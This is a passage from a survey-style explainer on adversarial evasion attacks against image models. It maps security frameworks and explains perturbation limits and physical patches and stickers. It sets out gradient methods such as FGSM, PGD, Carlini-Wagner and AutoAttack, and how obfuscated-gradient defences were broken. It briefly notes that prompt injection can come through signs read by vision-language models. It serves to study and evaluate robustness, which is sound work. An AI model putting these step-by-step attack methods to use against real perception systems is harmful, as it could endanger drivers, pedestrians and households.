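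A robot or car cannot ignore all written instructions, since it may have to follow a genuine detour sign. It has to work out who has the authority to instruct it, and the image may not show this. A more accurate vision model does not solve the problem, because it may just read a false sign more reliably. The AI Exchange considers prompt injection impossible to solve in the model alone under current architectures. It advises developers to limit what the system may do and to have people oversee critical actions.

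### ML01 in other frameworks

NIST and MITRE also separate evasion from prompt injection, but they tie each to a type of AI. NIST's taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, lists evasion under predictive AI, which includes classifiers, and prompt injection under generative AI. MITRE assigns its evasion technique only to predictive AI. ML01 easily covers a printed patch that makes a vision-language model describe a pedestrian who is not there, but the patch has no obvious place in the NIST and MITRE schemes. Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can perform predictive tasks, which is a reason to class the patch as evasion.

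NIST first published its guidelines in January 2024, as the 2023 edition, and has since replaced them with the 2025 edition. Both editions are voluntary.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding law for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk. Its fifth paragraph requires measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. In the Act, "model poisoning" means manipulating pre-trained components used in training, which is closer to OWASP's ML07 than to its ML10. The Act does not name prompt injection, but the fifth paragraph also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. The fourth paragraph, on resilience to errors and faults, covers the accidentally scratched lens.

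Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so developers should check the current timetable.

The table below starts from the AI Exchange's five kinds of evasion, divided mainly by what the attacker knows. The codes come from the 2025 NIST edition and the July 2026 release of ATLAS. All five kinds also fall under AML.T0015, ATLAS's general technique for evading a model.

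| OWASP AI Exchange | Machine Learning Top 10 | Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | MITRE (ATLAS) | AI Act, Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge evasion | ML01 | Black-box evasion, NISTAML.025 | Black-box optimization, AML.T0043.001 | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Perfect-knowledge evasion | ML01 | Evasion, NISTAML.022 | White-box optimization, AML.T0043.000 | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
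| Transfer attack | ML01, preceded by ML05 if the attacker stole the model | Discussed under evasion, no separate code | Black-box transfer, AML.T0043.002 | Adversarial examples or model evasion; also confidentiality attacks if the attacker stole the model |
| Partial-knowledge evasion | ML01 | Gray-box attack, no separate code | No separate technique | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
| Evasion after data poisoning | ML02, ML07 or ML10 for planting the trigger; ML01 for showing it | Backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.023, or clean-label backdoor, NISTAML.021 | Poison AI model, AML.T0018.000, then insert backdoor trigger, AML.T0043.004 | Data poisoning or model poisoning, then model evasion |

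## What the attacker may change in the image or the scene

The AI Exchange's five kinds of evasion do not specify how much the attacker may change. The change can range from an invisible shift in every pixel to a sticker on a stop sign. Researchers usually limit it with a distance function and a maximum distance, as Biggio and colleagues did for PDF files. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) writes these as the pair (d, ε).

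### Four ways to limit a perturbation

The most common distance functions are norms, which reduce the perturbation r to a single number:

‖r‖∞ = max |rᵢ|

‖r‖₂ = √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²)

‖r‖₀ = the number of values with rᵢ ≠ 0

L∞ is the largest change to any one value in the image, L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L0 is the number of values the attacker changes. A patch limit instead lets the attacker paint anything, but only inside one region.

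The table applies an example of each limit to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values between 0 and 1.

| Limit | Values open to change | Largest change to one value | Greatest total length (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 8/255 | 150,528 | 8 of 255 brightness steps | 12.2 |
| L2 of 12.2 | 150,528 | All 255 steps | 12.2 |
| L0 of 300 | Any 300 | All 255 steps | 17.3 |
| Patch of 50 by 50 pixels | 7,500 | All 255 steps | 86.6 |

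If every value changes by the full 8/255, or about 0.031, the perturbation's L2 length is 0.031 × √150,528, or about 12.2. An attacker with an L2 limit of 12.2 can spread the change evenly or use it all to turn 49 black pixels white. The patch covers 5% of the pixels, but its perturbation can be seven times as long. A model that withstands every perturbation within 8/255 may therefore still fail on a small sticker.

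Researchers rarely justify the value they choose for ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) examined 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one value. It recommends plotting a curve over many values, because results at 8/255 alone cannot show which model would do better at 16/255.

With a limit in place, it is possible to define what it means to resist an attack. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call a model F locally robust at an image x if its answer stays the same everywhere within the limit:

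‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x)

This definition does not require the answer to be right. A door camera that answers "stranger" to every picture is locally robust everywhere, even though it never recognizes a resident. Robust accuracy counts a test image only if the model is locally robust on it and also classifies it correctly.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

The norms assume that the attacker can set each pixel, as in a digital attack. An attacker can sometimes do this without uploading an image. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, describes an attack that intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes it.

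A physical attacker, who alters the scene, has much less control. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, describe the obstacles for someone who alters a road sign:

- The camera's distance and angle change constantly, as do light and weather.
- The attacker can alter the sign but not the background, which looks different from every position.
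- The camera has to register the pattern, so a change of a few brightness steps may vanish.
- Printers cannot produce every colour and make errors with those they can.

The attacker can avoid some of these obstacles by tampering with the camera. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a dotted sticker for the lens, so the attacker does not have to touch the objects in view. This requires physical access to the camera, which is easy to get if the camera is at a front door and harder if it is on someone else's car.

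Early tests of printed attacks had mixed results. Kurakin and colleagues showed in 2016 that some adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone, but they held the phone almost straight in front of the page. Other researchers found that examples made by the standard methods often stopped working when the angle changed slightly.

### Expectation over transformation

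Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved much of this problem by including the changing conditions in the search for the pattern. Their method, expectation over transformation, works as follows:

1. Start with the object's ordinary colours.
2. Draw a random set of conditions, such as angle, distance, brightness and printing error, and compute the picture a camera would take under each.
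3. Compute the model's loss for the target class on every picture and take the average.
4. Use the gradient to adjust the pattern slightly so that the average falls.
5. Draw new conditions and repeat.

As a formula, the attacker looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

E[log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

where t is one random draw of conditions and E is the average over all draws. The second term penalises visible differences from the original object x, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

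Averaging the loss favours patterns that work in every condition over patterns that work very well in only one. Suppose one pair of printed glasses gives a stranger a "resident" probability of 0.9 by day and 0.1 at night, while another pair gives 0.6 at both times. The average loss is 1.20 for the first pair and 0.51 for the second, so the search moves towards the second.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on Inception-v3, a standard image classifier whose weights they had. They picked the target classes at random. The classifier gave the target class 96.4% of the time on average for 1,000 flat images, each tested under 1,000 random conditions. The average was 83.4% for 200 simulated three-dimensional objects, though the rate was much lower for some of them.

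They then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times while walking around it. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in only 2. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 and "baseball" in 10. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so the pattern caused the errors.

The method may fail in conditions that the attacker did not sample. Sampling a wider range helps, but it usually requires a larger perturbation, and with a wide enough range no pattern will work. The door camera is easier to attack than a moving car because the camera is fixed and visitors stand in roughly the same place.

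### The toaster patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, extended the averaging to the scene itself. They looked for a patch p that would make a classifier answer "toaster" whatever else was in the picture:

maximise E[log P(toaster | A(p, x, l, t))]

Here A pastes the patch into a photograph x at location l after applying a transformation t, such as rotation or scaling. Because the average covers many photographs, the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. One person can design the patch and others can download and print it.

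For each patch size, the patch was pasted at random positions into 400 test photographs. The tests used five well-known classifiers and compared patches built with access to the tested model, patches built on four models and tested on the fifth, and an ordinary picture of a toaster. The ordinary toaster was much less effective than the optimised patches, so their success can't be explained by the classifiers simply recognising a toaster.

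In the best-known demonstration from "Adversarial Patch", a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When the researchers put a printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They tested only one scene in this demonstration and had used the same classifier to design the patch. On a phone app whose model they did not have, the patch worked only if it filled a large part of the picture.

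Brown and colleagues suggest that the patch works because a classifier has to choose one label for a picture that may contain several things, so the most conspicuous object determines the label. They expected an object detector, which can report several objects, to report both a toaster and the banana. Success against a classifier is therefore weak evidence that the patch would work against a product that uses a detector.

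### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues wanted a vision model to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Because simulation can miss physical effects, they designed the pattern by averaging over real photographs of signs at different distances and angles as well as simulated changes. A mask kept the pattern on the sign and could shape it like graffiti, which passers-by tend to ignore.

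They also added a penalty for colours that a printer cannot produce, adapted from earlier work on printed glasses:

NPS = Σ Π |p̂ − p|

For each colour p̂ in the pattern, the product runs over all printable colours p. If p̂ matches any of them exactly, one factor is zero and the colour adds nothing to the penalty.

In the lab test, the researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. In the drive-by test, they filmed it from a car that started about 250 feet away and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, then classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the chosen speed limit and had recognised a clean sign under the same conditions. They trained both classifiers themselves, one on American signs and one mainly on German signs.

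| Pattern | Classifier | Lab | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | American signs | 67% | No test |
| Black and white stickers | American signs | 100% | 85% |
| Black and white stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed in five of the 15 positions, all of them within 10 feet of the sign.

These figures overstate the danger to a car in one respect. The researchers cropped each picture by hand so that the sign filled the frame, but a car has to find the sign first. With roughly random crops, the stickers produced the chosen speed limit 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. Any wrong answer could still be dangerous, and the classifiers were wrong 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

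*Adversarial camera stickers* reports that Lu and colleagues failed to fool leading object detectors of the time with these attacks. Eykholt and colleagues later fooled a detector with an improved version. These older experiments do not measure the risk to cars now on the road, but their test design, with clean controls and a moving camera, is still useful.

### Printed decals seen from the air

In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured the physical limits instead of estimating them. They designed a flat decal, 2 metres wide, to hide a vehicle from a model analysing pictures taken from above, and tested it on detectors and on segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel.

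A chart of 216 colours, printed and then scanned, showed which colours the printer could produce. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the requested ones. Height also limited the detail in the image. The digital design was 256 dots wide, but at the chosen resolution the decal was only about 36 image pixels wide, so each pixel blended about seven dots in each direction and the finest detail disappeared.

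In simulation, limiting the attack to colours a printer can produce strengthened it against three of six ordinary segmentation models and weakened it against two of four detectors. The researchers tried eleven more decals to find out why, but neither the number of colours nor their vividness explained the difference.

They compared each attack with an ordinary decal of the same size, which mattered most for the detectors. The optimised decals hid 3% to 7% of the vehicles that a detector had found without them, but ordinary decals already hid 1% to 5%. Optimising the pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points. Without this control, researchers could credit the pattern with an effect that any object on the roof would have.

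The simulated attack succeeded against one segmentation model in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up and in under 4% from above 50 metres, with the camera looking almost straight down. The success rate also fell sharply when one decal had to work on every vehicle. In 24 test pictures, a single printable decal succeeded in 42%, while a separate unrestricted pattern for each picture succeeded every time. The separate patterns are impractical because the attacker would have to know the exact picture in advance.

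For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues put printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from a distance scaled to match the simulated heights. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 usable pairs of photographs, with and without the decal. Zero successes in n independent trials put an upper bound on the true success rate, with 95% confidence:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

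For n = 21 this is 13.3%, which is above the 12.1% measured in simulation from nearly overhead. The test therefore does not show that printed decals work worse than simulated ones.

The real bound is probably looser, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera poses and pictures from the same pose resemble each other. Counting only the poses as independent trials raises the bound to about 35%. The study also did not test a full-size vehicle outdoors, so it is weak evidence either way about an actual drone.

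### The argument for testing small perturbations

Printed patterns are plainly visible, yet much of the research on defences concerns changes that people can hardly see. The security argument for studying them has four premises:

1. A small enough perturbation does not change what a picture shows, so the right answer stays the same.
2. If the model's answer changes anyway, at least one of its two answers is wrong.
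3. An attacker who would profit from such an error will search for it and can find it.
4. Real attackers can do at least as much as the small limit allows.

It follows that a model that fails within a small limit is not secure against real attackers.

The first two premises reduce the work of testing, because the tester already knows the right answer for the altered picture and does not need a person to label it. The third is why random tests are not enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

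The fourth premise is the weakest. Carlini and colleagues write that failure within a small limit "almost certainly" implies failure under more realistic conditions, but do not prove it. Mangal and colleagues, who defend research on small limits, acknowledge the objection that these limits make the attacker both too weak and too strong. Real attackers can make larger changes, but many cannot control every pixel. The stranger at the door can choose a pair of glasses but cannot adjust the pixels showing the wall behind. The premise therefore fits a website that accepts image files much better than a camera.

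### Whether attackers need to hide the change

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers are rarely limited to small changes to an image. They group attackers by what they may submit and look for a realistic example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture with changes nobody can detect | None that they found compelling |
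| A given picture with any change that preserves its content | Someone streams a pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor wears a disguise that must fool cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries certain content | A spammer sends an advertisement as an image |
| Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

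Attackers may prefer a subtle change because it takes longer to discover, but they can use an obvious one if the subtle one fails. For example, viewers of the pirated match will accept a cropped picture. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can also knock the stop sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. A sideways shift of one pixel is barely visible but changes most of the pixel values, often by a lot. Two pictures at the same L2 distance from an original can look very different from each other.

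A model that resists small changes to an image may still fail against large, crude ones. Gilmer and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3, and altered only the background around each digit. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and it took a median of six attempts to cause an error. Both tests used handwritten digits, which are a simple case.

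They also warn that many defences against small perturbations increase errors on ordinary pictures, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until one gets through. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, partly disagreed. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. Small perturbations often produce such errors.

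Goodfellow also co-wrote a paper with Carlini and colleagues that replies to the objection. They concede that small perturbation limits are a "highly limited" model of real threats, but value them because they give researchers something precise to measure. Nobody has a formula for "looks the same to a person" or "would not make a guard suspicious". Mangal and colleagues therefore treat resistance to small perturbations as a minimum requirement, and *RobustBench* (2020), which describes a public ranking of defended models, calls it necessary but not sufficient.

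This reply justifies using small limits to reject a model, but not to approve one. Failing such a test is also weaker grounds for rejection if the attacker can change only the scene. For the door camera, a better test would compare ordinary glasses with printed patterns optimised for the camera's position and lighting. If the landlord also accepts uploaded photographs, the small-limit test becomes directly relevant, as do tests with patches and other visible changes.

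## White-box attacks: using the model's own gradients

A perturbation limit caps how much an attacker may change an image, but the attacker still has to find a change that works. Under a limit of 8/255, most of the 150,528 values in a typical input image can take 17 different settings, which gives far too many combinations to try. An attacker who has the model can use its gradient to search for a change instead.

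### What counts as white-box access

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box attacker as someone with full access to the classifier's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), its weights and any defence around it. If the defence makes random choices, such as resizing each picture by a random amount, the attacker knows how likely each choice is but not which one comes next.

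The attacker also needs to know the preprocessing, such as the door camera's cropping and shrinking. If g is the preprocessing and f is the model, the product computes f(g(x)), and an attacker who alters the picture x needs the gradient through both. Someone who has the weights but guesses the wrong shrinking method will optimise the picture for an input the model never receives.

| What the attacker has | White-box? | What the attacker can do |
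|---|---|---|
| Architecture, weights, preprocessing and defence | Yes | Compute gradients for any picture without contacting the product |
| Architecture and weights | Only if the product adds no other steps | Compute the model's gradients and guess the steps around it |
| Training data and training method | No | Train a similar model and use its gradients |
| The product's scores for submitted pictures | No | Estimate the gradient from many queries |
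| The product's final answer | No | Search by trial and error |

An attacker who has the training data and the training program still does not have the target's weights. Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Researchers have used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for slightly different sets of knowledge, so Athalye and colleagues recommend listing each thing the attacker knows.

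### One step on a four-pixel picture

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input values. The attacker raises each value by ε if its gradient is positive and lowers it by ε if its gradient is negative. The size of the gradient does not matter, because an L∞ limit lets each value change by the full ε regardless of its effect on the loss.

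A toy classifier with four grey pixels and three classes is small enough to attack by hand. Each score is a weighted sum of the pixels:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Weights for "cat" | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.1 |
| Weights for "lynx" | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Weights for "dog" | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.6 |

The picture shows a cat, and the classifier gets it right. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities of 0.41, 0.34 and 0.25, so the loss is −log 0.41, or 0.89. For a classifier of this kind, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

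∇ₓL = (p_cat − 1) · w_cat + p_lynx · w_lynx + p_dog · w_dog

where each w is a row of weights from the table. The result is (−0.59, 0.09, 0.25, 0), with signs (−, +, +, 0). Pixel 4 has no effect on the loss because it lowers all three scores equally.

With ε = 0.11, the attacker changes the picture to (0.49, 0.51, 0.61, 0.50). The scores become 0.99 for "cat", 1.01 for "lynx" and 0.60 for "dog", so the classifier outputs "lynx". The loss rises to 0.99. This attack is white-box because it uses the weights, and untargeted because the attacker only tried to make "cat" less likely. An attacker who wanted "dog" would have needed an ε of about 0.17.

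The method needs only one gradient per picture, whereas the search by Szegedy and colleagues solved an optimisation problem for each one. The method is exact for a model with two classes and a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it with an ε of 0.25 on such a model, which distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that classified all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered pictures at the same ε.

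### Why tiny changes add up

An ε of 0.11 is 28 of the 255 brightness steps in an image file, a change people would notice. The toy classifier needs such a large change because its input has so few pixels. Only pixels 1 and 2 affect the gap between "cat" and "lynx", and each narrows it by 0.11.

In a larger linear model, every pixel can contribute. If the gap between two scores is a weighted sum of n values, and the average size of the weights is m, an attacker who picks the right direction for each value can shift the gap by

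ε · m · n

The total grows with the number of values, but no single value changes by more than ε. If an image has 150,528 values and every weight is 0.01 in size, changing each value by one brightness step, which nobody would see, can shift the gap by 5.9. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the typical shift would be about 0.015, because random sums grow only with the square root of the number of values. This is why crafted perturbations do far more damage than noise of the same size.

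Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since they behave almost linearly. In one demonstration, they changed how GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified an image, using an ε equal to the smallest change in pixel value that an image file can store.

Later work disputes this explanation. A network with the common types of layer is made up of many linear pieces. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a picture and its fast-gradient version usually lie on different pieces, and that the path between them has significantly more bends than a path in a random direction. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the score of the attacker's chosen class rises in a nearly straight line between a picture and its adversarial example, with a correlation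 above 0.9. Both results can hold, since a path with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall. Near-linearity explains why tiny changes can be enough to fool a model, but it probably isn't the whole cause.

### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method uses only the gradient at the original picture. In a neural network the gradient can change on the way, so a direction that starts well may end badly. Kurakin and colleagues therefore split the attack into many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this approach, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual test of a defence. It works as follows:

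1. Start from a random picture within the limit around the original.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has gone past the limit back to it, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, and if the attack fails, try another random start.

As a formula, with Π for the correction in step 4:

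xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ)))

In the four-pixel example, three steps of 0.04 from the original picture lower pixel 1 to 0.48. The correction raises it to 0.49, the lowest value that ε = 0.11 allows. One large step gives the same result because the signs of the gradient never change.

On a real network, the extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a limit of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. Accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. A developer who tested only the one-step attack would have overstated the network's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

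They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several pictures. The runs ended at distinct altered pictures with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on the loss gradient would do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out rare perturbations with much higher loss that the search had missed. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, from December 2025, still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

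### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD looks for the most damaging picture within a fixed limit. Carlini and Wagner instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer t:

minimise ‖r‖₂² + c · f(x + r)

f(x′) = max(largest score other than z_t − z_t, −κ)

The first term keeps the perturbation r small. The second is positive while another class scores higher than t, so reducing it pushes the picture across the decision boundary. Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until t leads by a margin. An attacker who accepts any wrong answer can run the search for each wrong class and keep the smallest perturbation.

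The constant c balances the two terms. If it is too small, the picture never crosses the boundary, and if it is too large, the search changes the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each picture, narrowing the range each time, with up to 10,000 gradient steps per value.

They also replaced each pixel value with ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searched over w, so they never had to clip values to the permitted range. Finally, they rounded the result to whole brightness steps, because fractional changes would be lost when the attacker saved the file.

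On the four-pixel picture, the ideal change lowers pixel 1 by just over 0.1, raises pixel 2 by the same amount and leaves pixel 3 alone. Its L2 length is about 0.14, compared with 0.19 for the fast gradient sign method, which also changed pixel 3 even though doing so does not help "lynx" overtake "cat".

Much of the improvement came from the choice of the objective function f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions and found that the worst, cross-entropy, needed changes about three times as large as the best. For the L2 and L0 limits, their attacks needed perturbations two to ten times smaller than the best earlier attacks did. On Inception-v3, they could produce any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

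The same choice of f broke defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The method makes the network's scores about 100 times larger. If the toy classifier's scores were 110, 90 and 60, it would still classify the picture as "cat", but with a probability of about 0.999999998. Many programs round this to 1, and the cross-entropy gradient practically vanishes. Attacks that follow this gradient make little progress, although the decision boundary is as close as before. Carlini and Wagner used the scores directly and succeeded on every picture, which showed that the 0.5% rate reflected a weakness in the earlier attacks.

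### AutoAttack

Someone who tests a defence with PGD has to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice makes the defence look good. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, removed most of these choices. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- A version of PGD starts with a step of twice the limit. It halves the step when progress slows and continues from the best picture so far.
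- A second version does the same with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- An attack called FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's scores, so it is a black-box attack.

In its basic, untargeted form, the new loss is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

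where z_y is the score of the right class. For the four-pixel picture this is −(1.1 − 0.9) / (1.1 − 0.6), or −0.4. If all the scores are 100 times larger, it is still −0.4, so the trick behind defensive distillation has no effect on it.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from recent papers on defences, not counting models that make random choices. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

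One of these models kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack in the list and 0% against the second, though both use the model's gradient. Another kept 32.34% against the best gradient attack and 20.44% against the black-box Square Attack. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues scored only 3 percentage points below its earlier figure, which suggests their own PGD test was reasonably thorough.

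Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its settings are the same for every model, so it cannot exploit the details of a particular defence.

### Obscured gradients

Athalye and colleagues examined defences that make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. They call this "obfuscated gradients" and describe three causes. A defence may include a step with no usable gradient, it may make random choices that change the gradient each time, or it may repeat a computation so often that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes extremely large.

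They chose nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all with claims of white-box robustness. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits set in each paper. The table gives an example of each cause, all with a limit of 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defence | Why the gradient fails | How the attack gets around it | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
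|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns a value such as 0.66 into the digits 1111110000 | The digits jump from 0 to 1, with no slope in between | Use a smooth stand-in for the jumps when computing the gradient | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Each run gives a different gradient | Average the gradient over many random choices | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the picture with a generative model | The cleaning repeats too many computations | Treat the cleaning as if it left the picture unchanged when computing the gradient | 46% | 9% |

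The stand-in replaces the defence only in the gradient calculation. The attacker still runs each altered picture through the real defence to see the model's answer. The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but it is good enough for the attack to work over many steps.

The inventors of random resizing had considered an attack covering many more of the random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues succeeded by averaging over a sample of those choices, much as the designers of the 3D-printed turtle had averaged over camera angles.

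Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective when the two were combined. The new attack cut the combination's accuracy from a reported 80% to 30%, well below the result for adversarial training alone. The network had been trained only on weak attacks. The two defences in the study that did not obscure their gradients both used adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either.

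Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a test has run into obscured gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the perturbation.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient finds none.
- A larger limit does not raise the success rate.

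"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way to Resist Adversarial Examples" reported results that showed one of these signs. Adversarial examples made on another model reduced accuracy to 67%, but the paper's white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A white-box attacker can use examples from another model too, so a properly run white-box test would have reduced accuracy at least as much. A defence that shows none of these signs may still fail against a better attack.

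### The argument for white-box testing

Most attackers who try to fool a door camera have never seen its model's weights. The argument for testing as if they had is that a defence should not depend on secrecy, attackers can get hold of models, and weaker tests make a model look safer than it is.

The objection to relying on secrecy comes from cryptography, where designers assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except its key. This assumption applies less clearly to vision models, because the weights could count as part of the design or as the key. Athalye and colleagues hold that any convincing threat model must assume the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can submit queries, but they do not insist that the attacker knows the weights. They also note that one of the defences they broke, which rebuilds a picture from patches of clean images, may be stronger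 against an attacker who doesn't know the exact rebuilding method.

Model weights are a poor substitute for a cryptographic key, though. A company can replace a leaked key in seconds, but replacing leaked weights means retraining the model and sending it to every device. An attacker also doesn't need the exact weights, as they would with a key, because adversarial examples made on a nearly correct copy can work on the original model. These differences support testing a model against attackers who know its weights, even if the developer keeps them secret in practice.

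A weaker test should in theory never find more than a stronger one, since a white-box attacker can ignore the weights and do whatever a black-box attacker does. Results for the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues show how large the difference can be. All the rows with an attack use PGD with seven steps and the same limit:

| Model used to build the adversarial examples | Accuracy of the target network |
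|---|---|
| None (unaltered pictures) | 87.3% |
| An ordinary network without adversarial training | 86.0% |
| A separately trained copy with the same design and defence | 64.2% |
| The target network itself | 50.0% |

A developer who used only the ordinary network would conclude that the attack hardly works. But white-box access does not guarantee a strong test either. The testers of defensive distillation and thermometer encoding had the weights but used them badly, so they missed the flaws in both defences. A claim of white-box robustness is informative only if it names the attacks and the perturbation limit, and if the testers adapted the attacks to the defence.

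### How attackers come to hold a model

The easiest way for an attacker to get a model is to download it. Developers often build products on published image encoders, which turn a picture into numbers that other software can use. Li and colleagues warn that a weakness in a shared encoder such as CLIP carries over to the systems built on it, and they list an attack designed specifically for CLIP's encoder. If a company adds a few private layers to a public encoder, the attacker has white-box access to most of the model without having to steal it.

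The OWASP AI Exchange distinguishes between leaks of private models during development and leaks from the running system. A copy made from a model's answers does not give strict white-box access to the original, because the copy has its own weights.

Weights are much more likely to leak from cameras, phones and cars that run their own models than from online services. If the door camera's model runs on the device, anyone who buys a camera has a copy of the weights and can try to extract them. Encrypting the stored file makes this harder, but the device has to decrypt the weights to use them, and a skilled attacker may be able to read them from memory. If the model runs on the maker's server, a buyer receives only its outputs, and an attacker who wants the weights has to break into the server or get help from an employee.

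Research papers are a poor guide to how many attackers will use white-box attacks. In a table of 29 attacks on visual perception, Li and colleagues class 20 as white-box, but researchers choose this setting partly because it is convenient: they can attack their own models without having to steal one.

### Attackers who lack the weights

Carlini and Wagner argue that assuming this access is conservative and realistic even if most attackers lack it, because an attacker without the weights can use a transfer attack instead. Keeping the weights secret therefore does not rule out an attack, but it can make one less effective. In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, the target's accuracy was 14 points higher when the attacker had to use a separately trained copy. That attacker also knew the design and the training method, so someone with less information would probably do worse.

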